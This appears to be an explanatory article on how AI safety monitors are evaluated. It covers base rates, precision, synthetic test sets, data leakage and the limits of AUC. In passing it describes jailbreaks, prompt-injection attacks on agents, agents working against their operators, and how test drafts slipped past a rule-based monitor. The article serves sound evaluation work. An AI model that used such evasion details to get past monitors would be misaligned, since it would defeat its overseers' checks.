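# How the performance of AI safety monitors is measured and reported: synthetic tests, in-memory benchmarks and live use

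## Safety monitors and the conditions under which they are tested

An AI safety monitor is a system that scores what an AI model receives, writes, does or computes internally, and raises an alarm when the score suggests harm. AI companies run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. Some monitors look for people who misuse a model, for instance to prepare a cyberattack. Others check AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, for signs that an attacker has hijacked the agent or that the agent is working against its operator.

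Developers usually publish how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless items and how long one check takes. Both figures depend heavily on the data and the machine the developers used.

### From an item to an alarm

A safety monitor scores an item, which may be a single prompt, a prompt together with its answer (an exchange), one action by an agent, or the record of a whole session. A higher score means a more suspicious item, and a score above a threshold the operator has set beforehand raises an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence for Google DeepMind monitors meant to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, the company's language model. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing with the answer.

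The operator also decides what happens after an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) mentions stopping an agent's run, escalating the request and calling in a human. Blocking is the most drastic choice, since every false alarm then refuses a legitimate user. A false alarm does less harm if it only escalates the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which one monitor scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second monitor that uses more compute. An alarm from the first monitor leads only to a closer look, so many more false alarms are acceptable at that stage than from a monitor that blocks.

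An alarm may also go into a log or a queue for someone to read later. The education company MagicSchool does this with language-model evaluators that check the output of its teaching tools for safety and quality, separately from its real-time moderation. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators produced 140,000 flags in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The second model's disagreement does not prove a flag wrong, but analysts had to spend time on a queue of mostly unconfirmed flags, so false alarms take up analysts' time even when they block nobody.

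Every count depends on whether the developer is counting prompts, actions or whole tasks. Gao gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless checks. If a harmless task contains ten checks and the errors are independent, the monitor has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm during the task. A false-alarm figure therefore means little unless the developer states which unit it uses.

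### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors are rules, which compare the item with a fixed pattern or list, such as a regular expression (a search pattern for text) or a list of the tools an agent may use. A rule usually returns a match or no match rather than a graded score, and it misses whatever its author did not foresee.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's openly available models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe.

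A guard model is a separate language model that developers train or prompt to classify content as safe or unsafe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that the earliest guard models sorted single texts into a fixed set of harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard 4 also names the category that a text violates, and operators can change the categories without retraining the model. Qwen3Guard adds a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The error rates measured for such a model depend on whether the evaluator counts the middle verdict as an alarm.

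General-purpose language models can also act as monitors when a developer gives them a transcript and instructions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested one such monitor, AlignmentCheck, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's original request and a list of the agent's actions, and asks it to judge whether the newest step serves a purpose other than the user's. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, frontier AI companies have language models review transcripts of the agents they use internally, and human reviewers then examine the flagged ones. The agent has already acted by then, so the delay between action and alarm may be far longer than the milliseconds a single check takes.

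Operators often combine these kinds of monitor. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. A combined system has several thresholds and possible delays, so a single performance figure for it needs more explanation.

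### Counting right and wrong alarms

A hypothetical monitor scores 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of items that are harmful, is 0.01%.

A hypothetical monitor reads a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful items that a monitor flags. At a TPR of 50%, this monitor catches 50 harmful exchanges a day. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags. At an FPR of 1%, this monitor wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which here is 50 out of 10,049, or about 0.5%. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each flagged exchange, one day's flags would take about 335 hours to review.

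If the operator raised the threshold until the FPR was 0.05% and the TPR stayed at 50%, the monitor would produce about 500 false alarms and 50 true ones. Precision would rise to about 9%, so ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. A higher threshold usually lowers the TPR too, so 9% is optimistic. For half of the alarms to be real, even with the TPR at 50%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 harmless exchanges.

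Abbasi and colleagues give the general relation. With *b* for the base rate,

precision = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR).

When harm is rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is close to one, so the result depends mostly on the FPR. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two thirds of the alarms would be genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to about 58%. Changing the FPR has a much larger effect. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop reacting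 to them.

A test set can hide this because its makers choose the base rate. If someone tests the invented monitor on 500 harmful and 500 harmless exchanges, a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1% give 250 true alarms and 5 false ones. Precision is then 98%, compared with 0.5% for the same monitor at the same threshold in daily use. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that flags harmful text, makes the same point about its own balanced sets and recalculates precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Balanced or nearly balanced sets are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of monitors for AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the items in test sets that contained both classes.

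The ranking of competing products, like their precision, may change with the share of harmful inputs in the data. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, compares its own results with an earlier study of real user traffic. In that traffic, a few percent of inputs were harmful, and the smallest Qwen3Guard model had a precision of 11.4%, compared with 77.7% for a Polish guard model. On test sets rich in harmful text, a broad model that flags many inputs scores well. *Baszta* concludes that both results are right for their own data, but that neither ranking carries over to the other dataset.

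### Where a test takes place

Developers test monitors under three main conditions. Synthetic tests use examples that someone wrote or generated for the purpose. An in-memory benchmark keeps the monitor and its data in one process, with no network or storage access and no competing load. In live production, the monitor scores the traffic of real users, and its alarms take effect.

There are practical reasons to use synthetic data. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used artificial bundles of financial audit documents because experiments on client documents were not permitted and the experiment required known errors in known places. But a monitor's result applies only to the kind of harm in the test set. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in a curated collection and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On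 AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the text that an agent reads, it flagged 54% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless items. A buyer who saw only the curated result would greatly overestimate how well the model protects an agent.

In-memory benchmarks mainly measure speed. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed several checks for AI agents one at a time, in a loop of 10,000 calls with a mock client in place of a real language model. A check that searches the prompt with a regular expression took about 0.24 milliseconds on average. This is a sound measurement of the check's own computation, but it excludes time spent waiting for a network or for other users' requests.

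Logged traffic, one of two intermediate steps between the laboratory and live production, is recorded real use that a developer later replays through the monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. A sample of this size gives useful evidence about unwanted refusals but almost none about detection, because at the invented monitor's base rate it would contain on average only half a harmful exchange.

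Shadow deployment runs the monitor on live traffic without letting its alarms change anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and measured a flag rate of 0.05%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a monitor flags, rightly or wrongly, so it differs from the FPR, but the two are close when harm is very rare. A shadow run can also expose faults that a prepared test missed. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a rule against repeated boilerplate text misfired on the first production run because about ten content sources legitimately shared a star-rating field. The developers corrected the rule the same day, before its alarms had any effect, and there were no alarms in the following 26 days. This suggests that false alarms are rare after the correction, but it doesn't show that the monitor would have caught a real failure.

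Each condition supports some conclusions about detection, false alarms and delay, and leaves others open:

| Condition | Detection | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | TPR on the kinds of harm in the set; nothing on harm that its makers did not think of | FPR on prepared harmless items, which may be easier or harder than real ones | Nothing by itself; depends on where the test runs |
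| In-memory benchmark | Only what the loaded data can support | Only what the loaded data can support | Computing time of the check alone; no network, queues or competing load |
| Logged traffic | TPR only after people label the items, and harmful ones are scarce | Flag rate on past use; FPR after labelling | Computing time on real items; not the delay at the moment of use |
| Shadow deployment | Confirmed catches; misses stay unknown unless someone also checks unflagged items | Flag rate on current use; precision after review | Delay under real load, though users may not have to wait for the result |
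| Live production | Confirmed catches, plus misses that come to light later | Flag rate, precision after review, and the effect of false alarms on users | The full delay that users experience |

The rows mix two separate choices, where the data come from and where the monitor runs. A team can load a month of real exchanges onto one machine and score them in a loop, which gives realistic data but an unrealistic delay. It can also send synthetic attacks through a live service, which is useful for testing the whole pipeline. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any human reads it. GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.

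A single evaluation may also mix real and synthetic data, in which case neither label describes it well on its own. Kramár and colleagues combined real user traffic (with personal information removed), prompts that security experts had selected and labelled, and generated conversations. For their longest test items, they attached whole code repositories to real coding requests.

### An advertised figure

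Suppose the maker of the invented monitor advertises it as "AUC 0.95, 0.4 ms per check". AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. The advertisement gives no threshold, so a buyer cannot work out the number of alarms. An AUC of 0.95 is compatible with both operating points above, with 9,999 and about 500 false alarms a day. The buyer also cannot tell who wrote the harmful examples, whether the harmless ones resemble the buyer's traffic, or whether an item was a single prompt or a whole session.

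The speed figure comes with just as little explanation. At 0.4 milliseconds each, a million checks take less than seven minutes of computing time, but the 0.4 milliseconds may be an average that hides a few very slow checks. It may also leave out the time needed to send the text to the monitor and return the alarm. If the product combines a probe with a guard model, the maker may have timed the probe alone and calculated the AUC for the two together, in which case both figures would be correct but describe different systems.

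## Building test sets from synthetic examples

Developers use synthetic data both to train and to test safety monitors. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), the training data for probes is almost always synthetic because labelled examples of the target behaviour are scarce. A test on synthetic data can be good evidence, but the result depends on choices the developer made while building the set.

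### From a list of harms to labelled examples

A test set starts from a policy or a list of harms that the monitor should detect. If the description is short and general, the synthetic examples may leave out many of the cases it is meant to cover. Checkervarty trained probes to detect whether a model's reply follows the user's instruction, and tested them on six kinds of failure, such as refusing without good reason or contradicting a document the user had supplied. When the model generating the training conversations received only a general definition and one example, probes trained on 590 of those conversations averaged an AUC of 0.71. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when its training data came from the same source as the test data, so the task was learnable and the weakness was in the synthetic examples.

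The developer then turns the list into text, either with templates (sentences with slots to fill) or with a language model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write data for a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probe detects high-stakes interactions, conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious real-world harm. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for examples directly, the examples relied too much on a few telltale words, so they split the work into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, type of user and kind of harm. It then wrote a message for each situation in a specified tone, language, length and style. The researchers told it to keep the two messages in each pair as similar as possible.

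Each message now has an intended label, but the text may not fit it. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate every message from 1 to 10 for its stakes, and rate its own confidence on the same scale. They discarded messages with stakes between 4 and 7, a confidence below 8, or text dominated by words that gave away the label. The final set had about 8,000 messages. For two of the three behaviours in Checkervarty's evaluation data, two language models had to agree with the intended label, and people checked 30% to 40% of the examples.

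Filtering out borderline messages makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, because those are the messages on which a monitor is most likely to be wrong. In live use, the monitor has to score them too.

Finally, the developer splits the examples into a training set, which is used to train the monitor, and a test set, which should contain only cases that are new to the monitor.

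### Reasons for using synthetic examples

Harmful exchanges are rare in real use. At the base rate of 0.01% in the earlier example, a developer would have to read about five million exchanges to find 500 harmful ones. Reading them all would take about 167,000 hours at two minutes each. GPT-4o generated McKenzie and colleagues' entire dataset in about three hours.

Developers also know which synthetic examples contain harm, because they put it there. This lets them count the monitor's misses directly, which is rarely possible with real traffic. Since the examples contain no private conversations, developers can publish them so that other researchers can repeat the test.

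A synthetic environment lets researchers control when events happen. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that wait for an event on a website, such as a new job advertisement, and then respond to it. These agents are not safety monitors, but they too have to notice an event when it happens and stay quiet otherwise. The benchmark has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, each of which replays a script of events. Because the script sets the time of the event, the researchers can measure an agent's reaction time in seconds.

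Researchers can also replay the same tasks at a different speed. At normal speed, a task lasts up to ten minutes. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched this to forty minutes, an agent built on GPT-5.4 that slept between checks of the page cost a median of $4.65 per task. With a tool that watched the page for changes, the same model cost $0.48. On live websites, the two versions of the agent would have encountered different events, so it would have been hard to tell how much of the cost difference came from the tool.

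The event never happens in 20 of the tasks. Maldaner and colleagues included these tasks because an agent could otherwise pass many tasks by always announcing the event shortly before time ran out. Harmless items have the same function in a test of a safety monitor. GPT-5.4 passed 95% of the no-event tasks with the watching tool but only 70% when it slept between checks, because it sometimes stopped monitoring too early.

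The answers in a synthetic set still need checking. Maldaner and colleagues used an automatic test to confirm, for example, that a task fails if the agent reports the event before it happens and passes if the report comes afterwards. They also read every prompt and found ambiguities that the test had missed. In one task, the agent had to report messages about a failing payment system, but some background messages described problems on the checkout page, which a reasonable reader might also count. The researchers acknowledge that they traded realism for control. Because their events come at artificial times, the benchmark can't measure whether an agent would benefit from knowing how often a real website changes.

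### Examples that give away their label

A generating model may write harmful and harmless examples in different styles, and a monitor can then learn the style instead of the harm. McKenzie and colleagues checked for this with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word appears in a message. It labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. Words such as "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, and words such as "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" to low stakes. A monitor could therefore get a high score on this data without learning much about stakes.

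The harmless examples may also be too easy because they deal with different subjects. In one pair from McKenzie and colleagues, the high-stakes message asks how a coastal town can gather evidence against a chemical plant that discharges waste illegally, and the low-stakes message asks how a teacher can revive interest in a school composting project. The two are alike in tone and form, but a monitor that reacts to any mention of a chemical plant would get both right. It would also flag a student's question about how such a plant works. If a test has no harmless questions like that, its FPR will be too low, and a threshold set on it may produce many more false alarms on real users' prompts.

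Pairing similar harmful and harmless examples reduces the problem. For most of the data on harmful replies, Checkervarty paired each prompt with one harmful reply and one harmless one. A probe that recognises only the topic gives both the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Developers can also add real traffic, as Google DeepMind's team did, to get harmless examples that nobody wrote for the test.

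Another simple safeguard is to run a bag-of-words classifier on the test set. If it does nearly as well as the monitor, the test can't show that the monitor has learned anything beyond vocabulary. McKenzie and colleagues trained a similar word-based classifier on their synthetic data and found that it did much worse than their probe on datasets from other sources. The probe had evidently learned more than a word list, though single words could still cause errors. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

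### Tests by the author of the rules

When the same people write a monitor's rules and its test, their knowledge of the rules affects the result. They may think only of violations the rules already cover, which makes the monitor look better than it is. They may also target the weak points they know about, which may make the result worse than in ordinary use.

Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, took the second approach. Their monitor uses fixed text patterns to check draft replies to business emails for personal data and for promises the company should not make. The test set of 29 drafts included at least ten clear violations and eight clean drafts. The team wrote the rest to get past the monitor's patterns.

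In a set of 29 drafts, the monitor caught 11 of 16 violations, a recall (TPR) of 0.688, and wrongly blocked 4 of 13 clean drafts, or 30.8%. Its precision was 0.733. With so few examples, the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere between about 44% and 86%, even if the 16 violations had been a random sample of real ones.

The test drafts were not a random sample, so Grynets and colleagues do not treat the results as estimates of the monitor's error rates in production. Drafts from an ordinary day would contain fewer violations designed to escape detection, and probably fewer harmless numbers that look like sensitive ones. The team concludes that only a representative sample of real traffic could show how often the monitor errs in use.

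The test is still useful because it shows how the monitor fails, and a developer can fix those faults without knowing how common they are. All the missed violations had an unexpected form, such as a bank account number in lower case, a card number with dots between the digits, or "we'll guarantee" in place of a listed phrase. All the false alarms came from harmless numbers with the same format as sensitive ones, such as a 16-digit order reference that the monitor flagged as a card number.

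### Near-copies in training and test data

Suppose a developer writes 50 templates for harmful requests and fills in each one in 40 ways, giving 2,000 items. One template might be "How do I get into my [relative]'s [account] without the password?", with a sister's email account in one variant and a father's bank account in another. A monitor that detects one variant will usually detect the other 39, so the set contains only about 50 independent cases.

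The number of independent cases determines the margin of error. If the monitor flags 90% of the items, the 95% margin for 2,000 independent items is about 1.3 percentage points either way. For 50 independent cases, it is about 8 points. In practice, variants of one template sometimes get different verdicts, and the effective number of cases is then

effective cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

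where *n* is the number of items, *m* the number of variants per template, and *r* the correlation between the monitor's verdicts on two variants of the same template. With *r* = 1 the formula gives 50 cases. With *r* = 0.5 it gives about 98, still far fewer than 2,000.

A random split into training and test parts creates a more serious problem, known as leakage. Suppose each item has an 80% chance of going into the training part and a 20% chance of going into the test part. The probability that all 40 variants of a template land in the training part is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. With 50 templates, the chance that every template has variants in both parts is more than 99%. The monitor can then do very well by recognising sentences from its training, and the developer learns nothing about how it would handle a 51st template.

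The developer can avoid this by splitting the templates instead of the items, for example with 40 templates for training and 10 for testing. The test set still has 400 items, but they amount to only about ten independent cases. Repeating the split five times, with a different ten templates held back each time, lets the developer test on all 50. A more precise result requires new templates, because further variants of the old ones add very little.

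Leakage is harder to see when a language model writes the examples, because there are no visible templates. In a procedure like McKenzie and colleagues', GPT-4o can write several messages for one situation, so these should all stay in the same part of the data split. Checkervarty compared every generated training set with the evaluation data and found no exact copies or near-duplicates. This check is worth making, but it may miss messages that describe the same scenario in different words.

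### Planted errors that leave no trace

A planted error can test a monitor that watches another AI system at work only if the error leaves some trace in what the monitor sees. The planted errors in the audit-document testbed of *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* left no such trace. The researchers generated 120 bundles for fictional manufacturing companies, each with ten related documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean, and the other 100 each contained one error. The errors covered five types and four levels of difficulty, and independent checks confirmed that every error was in its intended place.

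An early version of an AI auditing system processed the bundles and clean versions of the 100 faulty ones, which made 220 runs in total. Eight monitors examined the system's processing records for signs of trouble. The researchers had expected more variable results when a bundle contained an error, but the alarms for clean and faulty bundles were indistinguishable.

The monitors missed these errors because a wrong total or date made no difference to the records they read, not because the errors were too subtle. The AI system treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents with one another received none. The experiment therefore does not show whether the monitors could find such errors in a working system.

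A fault in the testbed caused 220 of the 243 findings that the monitors rated critical. All 220 came from one monitor, which reported missing documents once in every run. The simulator had counted hidden macOS files, so the monitor checked for 20 documents when only ten existed. If the researchers had tested it only on the 100 faulty bundles, its true positive rate would have been 100%, but it also raised an alarm in all 120 clean runs, which made its false positive rate 100%.

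### From synthetic data to other sources

A developer can measure how much of a synthetic result carries over to other data. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe only on synthetic messages and tested it on new synthetic messages and on six datasets from other sources. Five contained natural text: conversations with an AI assistant, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The sixth was a synthetic collection of conversations in which a model uses software tools.

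The probe's AUC was above 0.99 on the new synthetic messages and averaged about 0.916 on the six other datasets. This means that it ranked a low-stakes item above a high-stakes one in about 1 of 12 pairs on the other datasets, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 on the synthetic messages. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes items, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe should not be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but that it could serve as a first filter that needs little compute.

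Several of the errors came from kinds of text that the synthetic data lacked. The synthetic messages averaged about 99 tokens, while the averages of the other datasets ranged from 23 to 804. On the social media posts, the probe raised false alarms for short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?". In the tool-use data, it missed routine requests for stock prices that were high-stakes only because a financial company relied on the answers for trading. Also training the probe on as few as 32 examples from the target dataset improved the results considerably, so a small amount of real data can make up for some of what the synthetic data lacks.

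Even the figure of 0.916 may be too high. GPT-4o wrote the training data and also labelled the six other datasets, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o tends to label as high-stakes. On a small sample, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another. On the attempts to provoke harmful answers, however, they agreed only 75% of the time. The researchers also discarded ambiguous items and made half of the remaining ones high-stakes. The figure therefore measures performance on clear cases, in data with a far larger share of high-stakes items than most real traffic.

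Checkervarty also found that generated data gave better results than data from existing sources. In one experiment, the probe was trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others. When a language model had written all the conversations, the AUC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. When the conversations came from the same sources as the evaluation datasets, it was 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. This is probably because different kinds of conversation resemble each other more when the same model has written them all. A monitor that copes with new kinds of harm in a synthetic test may therefore do worse with real users.

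### Conclusions that a well-built set supports

A developer can avoid most of these faults by keeping examples that share a template or situation on the same side of the split, adding harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones, and having someone who does not know the monitor's rules write part of the test. The resulting TPR is good evidence of how often the monitor flags new examples of the listed harms in the styles and languages the set contains. It is not evidence about other harms, and the FPR applies to real traffic only as far as the harmless examples resemble that traffic.

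Comparisons between monitors are more reliable than the absolute figures, because every monitor scores the same items with the same known answers. A developer can also repeat the test after each change to a monitor to check whether it still catches what it caught before. But comparisons can mislead if the set favours one type of monitor. If the labels can be guessed from the generator's style, a monitor that has learned that style will score higher than one that has learned to recognise the harm.

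A monitor's failures on a synthetic set are often more informative than its successes. It may pass because the examples were easy or familiar, but missing a clear, correctly labelled violation shows a real weakness, even if nobody yet knows how often that kind of violation occurs in live use.

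## What AUC measures and what it leaves out

Developers usually summarize a monitor's performance on a test set by its AUC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of harmful items the monitor flags against the share of harmless items it flags, at every possible threshold.

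### From scores to a curve

Suppose a monitor scores nine exchanges. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. As the operator lowers the threshold, the monitor flags more exchanges of both kinds:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 25% | 0% |
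| 0.75 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. With so few exchanges, the curve looks like a staircase. Each newly flagged harmful exchange moves it up by a quarter, and each newly flagged harmless one moves it to the right by a fifth.

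The area under this staircase consists of five columns, one for each harmless exchange. Each column is 0.2 wide, and its height is the share of harmful exchanges that score above that harmless one. Only one of the four harmful exchanges scores above the harmless one at 0.8, so that column is 0.25 high. The columns for 0.5 and 0.4 are 0.75 high, and those for 0.2 and 0.1 are 1 high. The area is therefore 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

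Counting pairs gives the same result. Four harmful and five harmless exchanges form 20 pairs, and the harmful exchange scores higher in 15 of them, or 75%. The two methods always agree because each column shows the share of correctly ranked pairs for one harmless exchange. A pair with equal scores counts as half correct. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and a monitor that assigns scores at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

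### Why AUC is popular

A researcher can calculate an AUC before choosing a threshold or deciding what happens after an alarm. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical test statistics, points out that any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the AUC unchanged. This makes it easy to compare a probe that gives scores between 0 and 1 with a language model that rates suspicion from 1 to 10.

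The AUC also stays the same when harm becomes rarer. If a developer copies each of the five harmless exchanges ten times, the TPR and FPR at every threshold do not change, so the AUC is still 0.75. A developer can therefore estimate AUC on a balanced test set even though real traffic contains very little harm, as long as the harmful and harmless items each resemble those in real traffic.

AUC does not reflect how rare harm is or which threshold the operator uses, and the operator needs to know the effect of both. Precision falls as harm becomes rarer, but AUC does not change. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives an example from violence prediction, where a tool has an AUC of about 0.70. About 70% of its "high-risk" flags are correct when half the people in the data are violent, but only about 10% are when 3% are violent. The threshold matters just as much, because monitors with the same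 AUC can detect very different amounts of harm at the FPR the operator can tolerate.

### Three monitors with an AUC of 0.95

A simple model of the scores shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful items follow one with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread.

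The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless score then has mean μ and standard deviation √(1 + σ²). The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a threshold *z*, the share of harmful items above it is

TPR = Φ((μ − *z*) / σ).

Psychologists have long used this model to study how well people recognise things. In *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019) apply it to tests in which people say whether they have seen a word before, and note that scores for seen words often spread more widely than scores for new ones. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a monitor's scores for harmful and harmless cases have the same spread.

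An AUC of 0.95 requires μ / √(1 + σ²) to be about 1.645. If harmful scores have a standard deviation of 1, their mean must be about 2.33. With a standard deviation of 0.5 the mean is 1.84, and with a standard deviation of 2 it is 3.68. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold must be about 2.33 in all three cases, because the harmless scores are the same. For an FPR of 0.1% it must be about 3.09. The three monitors then have these TPRs:

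| FPR | TPR if σ = 0.5 | TPR if σ = 1 | TPR if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 22% | 62% |
| 1% | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| 20% | 98% | 93% | 92% |

In the middle case, the threshold for an FPR of 1% equals the mean harmful score, so the monitor catches exactly half the harmful items. If harmful scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, most of them lie just below the threshold. With a standard deviation of 2, many lie far above it, but some harmful items get very low scores. That monitor therefore catches slightly fewer harmful items than the others at an FPR of 20%, and this offsets its lead at low FPRs in the total area under the curve.

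In the earlier example of a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, each monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day at an FPR of 1%. The three monitors would catch 16, 50 and 75 of the 100 harmful exchanges. At an FPR of 0.1%, each would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the monitor with the narrowest spread would catch roughly one harmful exchange every two days. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on medical tests, gives a rough guide that rates any AUC between 0.9 and 1.0 as "excellent", a rating all three monitors would get.

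Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution exactly, so these formulas can't reliably give a monitor's TPR from its published AUC. The spread of scores is also usually unknown, and it may depend on the test set as well as the monitor. A mixture of blatant and subtle harms will probably produce a wider range of scores than many variants of one request.

### TPR at a fixed FPR

The most direct alternative is to choose an acceptable FPR and report the TPR at that rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports recall at an FPR below 10%. It avoids the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because F1 changes with the share of harmful items in the test set.

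The chosen FPR has to suit the number of checks the monitor makes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tests detectors that look for manipulation of an industrial plant. A detector that checks every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so an FPR of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day and 0.1% means about three. For a chat service with a million exchanges a day, an FPR of 10% would mean about 100,000 false alarms. A good TPR at that FPR is little evidence of how well a monitor would perform if it could raise only about 1,000 false alarms a day.

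A small test set has too few harmless items to measure the TPR at a very low FPR. With 500 harmless items, an FPR of 1% allows five false alarms, and 0.1% allows none. In the nine-exchange example, the FPR jumps from 0% to 20%, so the TPR "at 1%" is the TPR at zero false alarms, which is 25%. When the FPR jumps like this, *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* reports the TPR at the last point on the ROC curve that stays within the limit. Drawing a straight line between two points would give a TPR that no single threshold can produce.

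Coarse scores cause similar jumps. If a language model rates each item with a whole number from 1 to 10 and gives the top rating to 2% of harmless items, the monitor can keep its FPR at or below 1% only by never raising an alarm. The misuse benchmark averages several ratings of the same item, which produces values between the whole numbers and so allows more thresholds, but requires more calls to the model.

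TPR at a fixed FPR describes only one point on the curve. In the table above, a developer who reports results at 20% FPR would rank the monitor with the narrowest spread first, although it is by far the worst at 1%. The choice of FPR therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the results.

### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. It describes a range of strict thresholds instead of a single one. Because the raw area is hard to interpret, researchers often rescale it so that a random monitor gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If *A* is the area between an FPR of 0 and an FPR of α, the rescaled value is

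partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (*A* − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)).

Here α²/2 is the area a random monitor would have over the same range, and α is the area for a perfect monitor. *Stemma* (2026), which tests methods for detecting whether one language model derives from another, uses this formula with α = 0.05. With the same α, the three monitors have partial AUCs of about 0.68, 0.80 and 0.89, although all three have a full AUC of 0.95.

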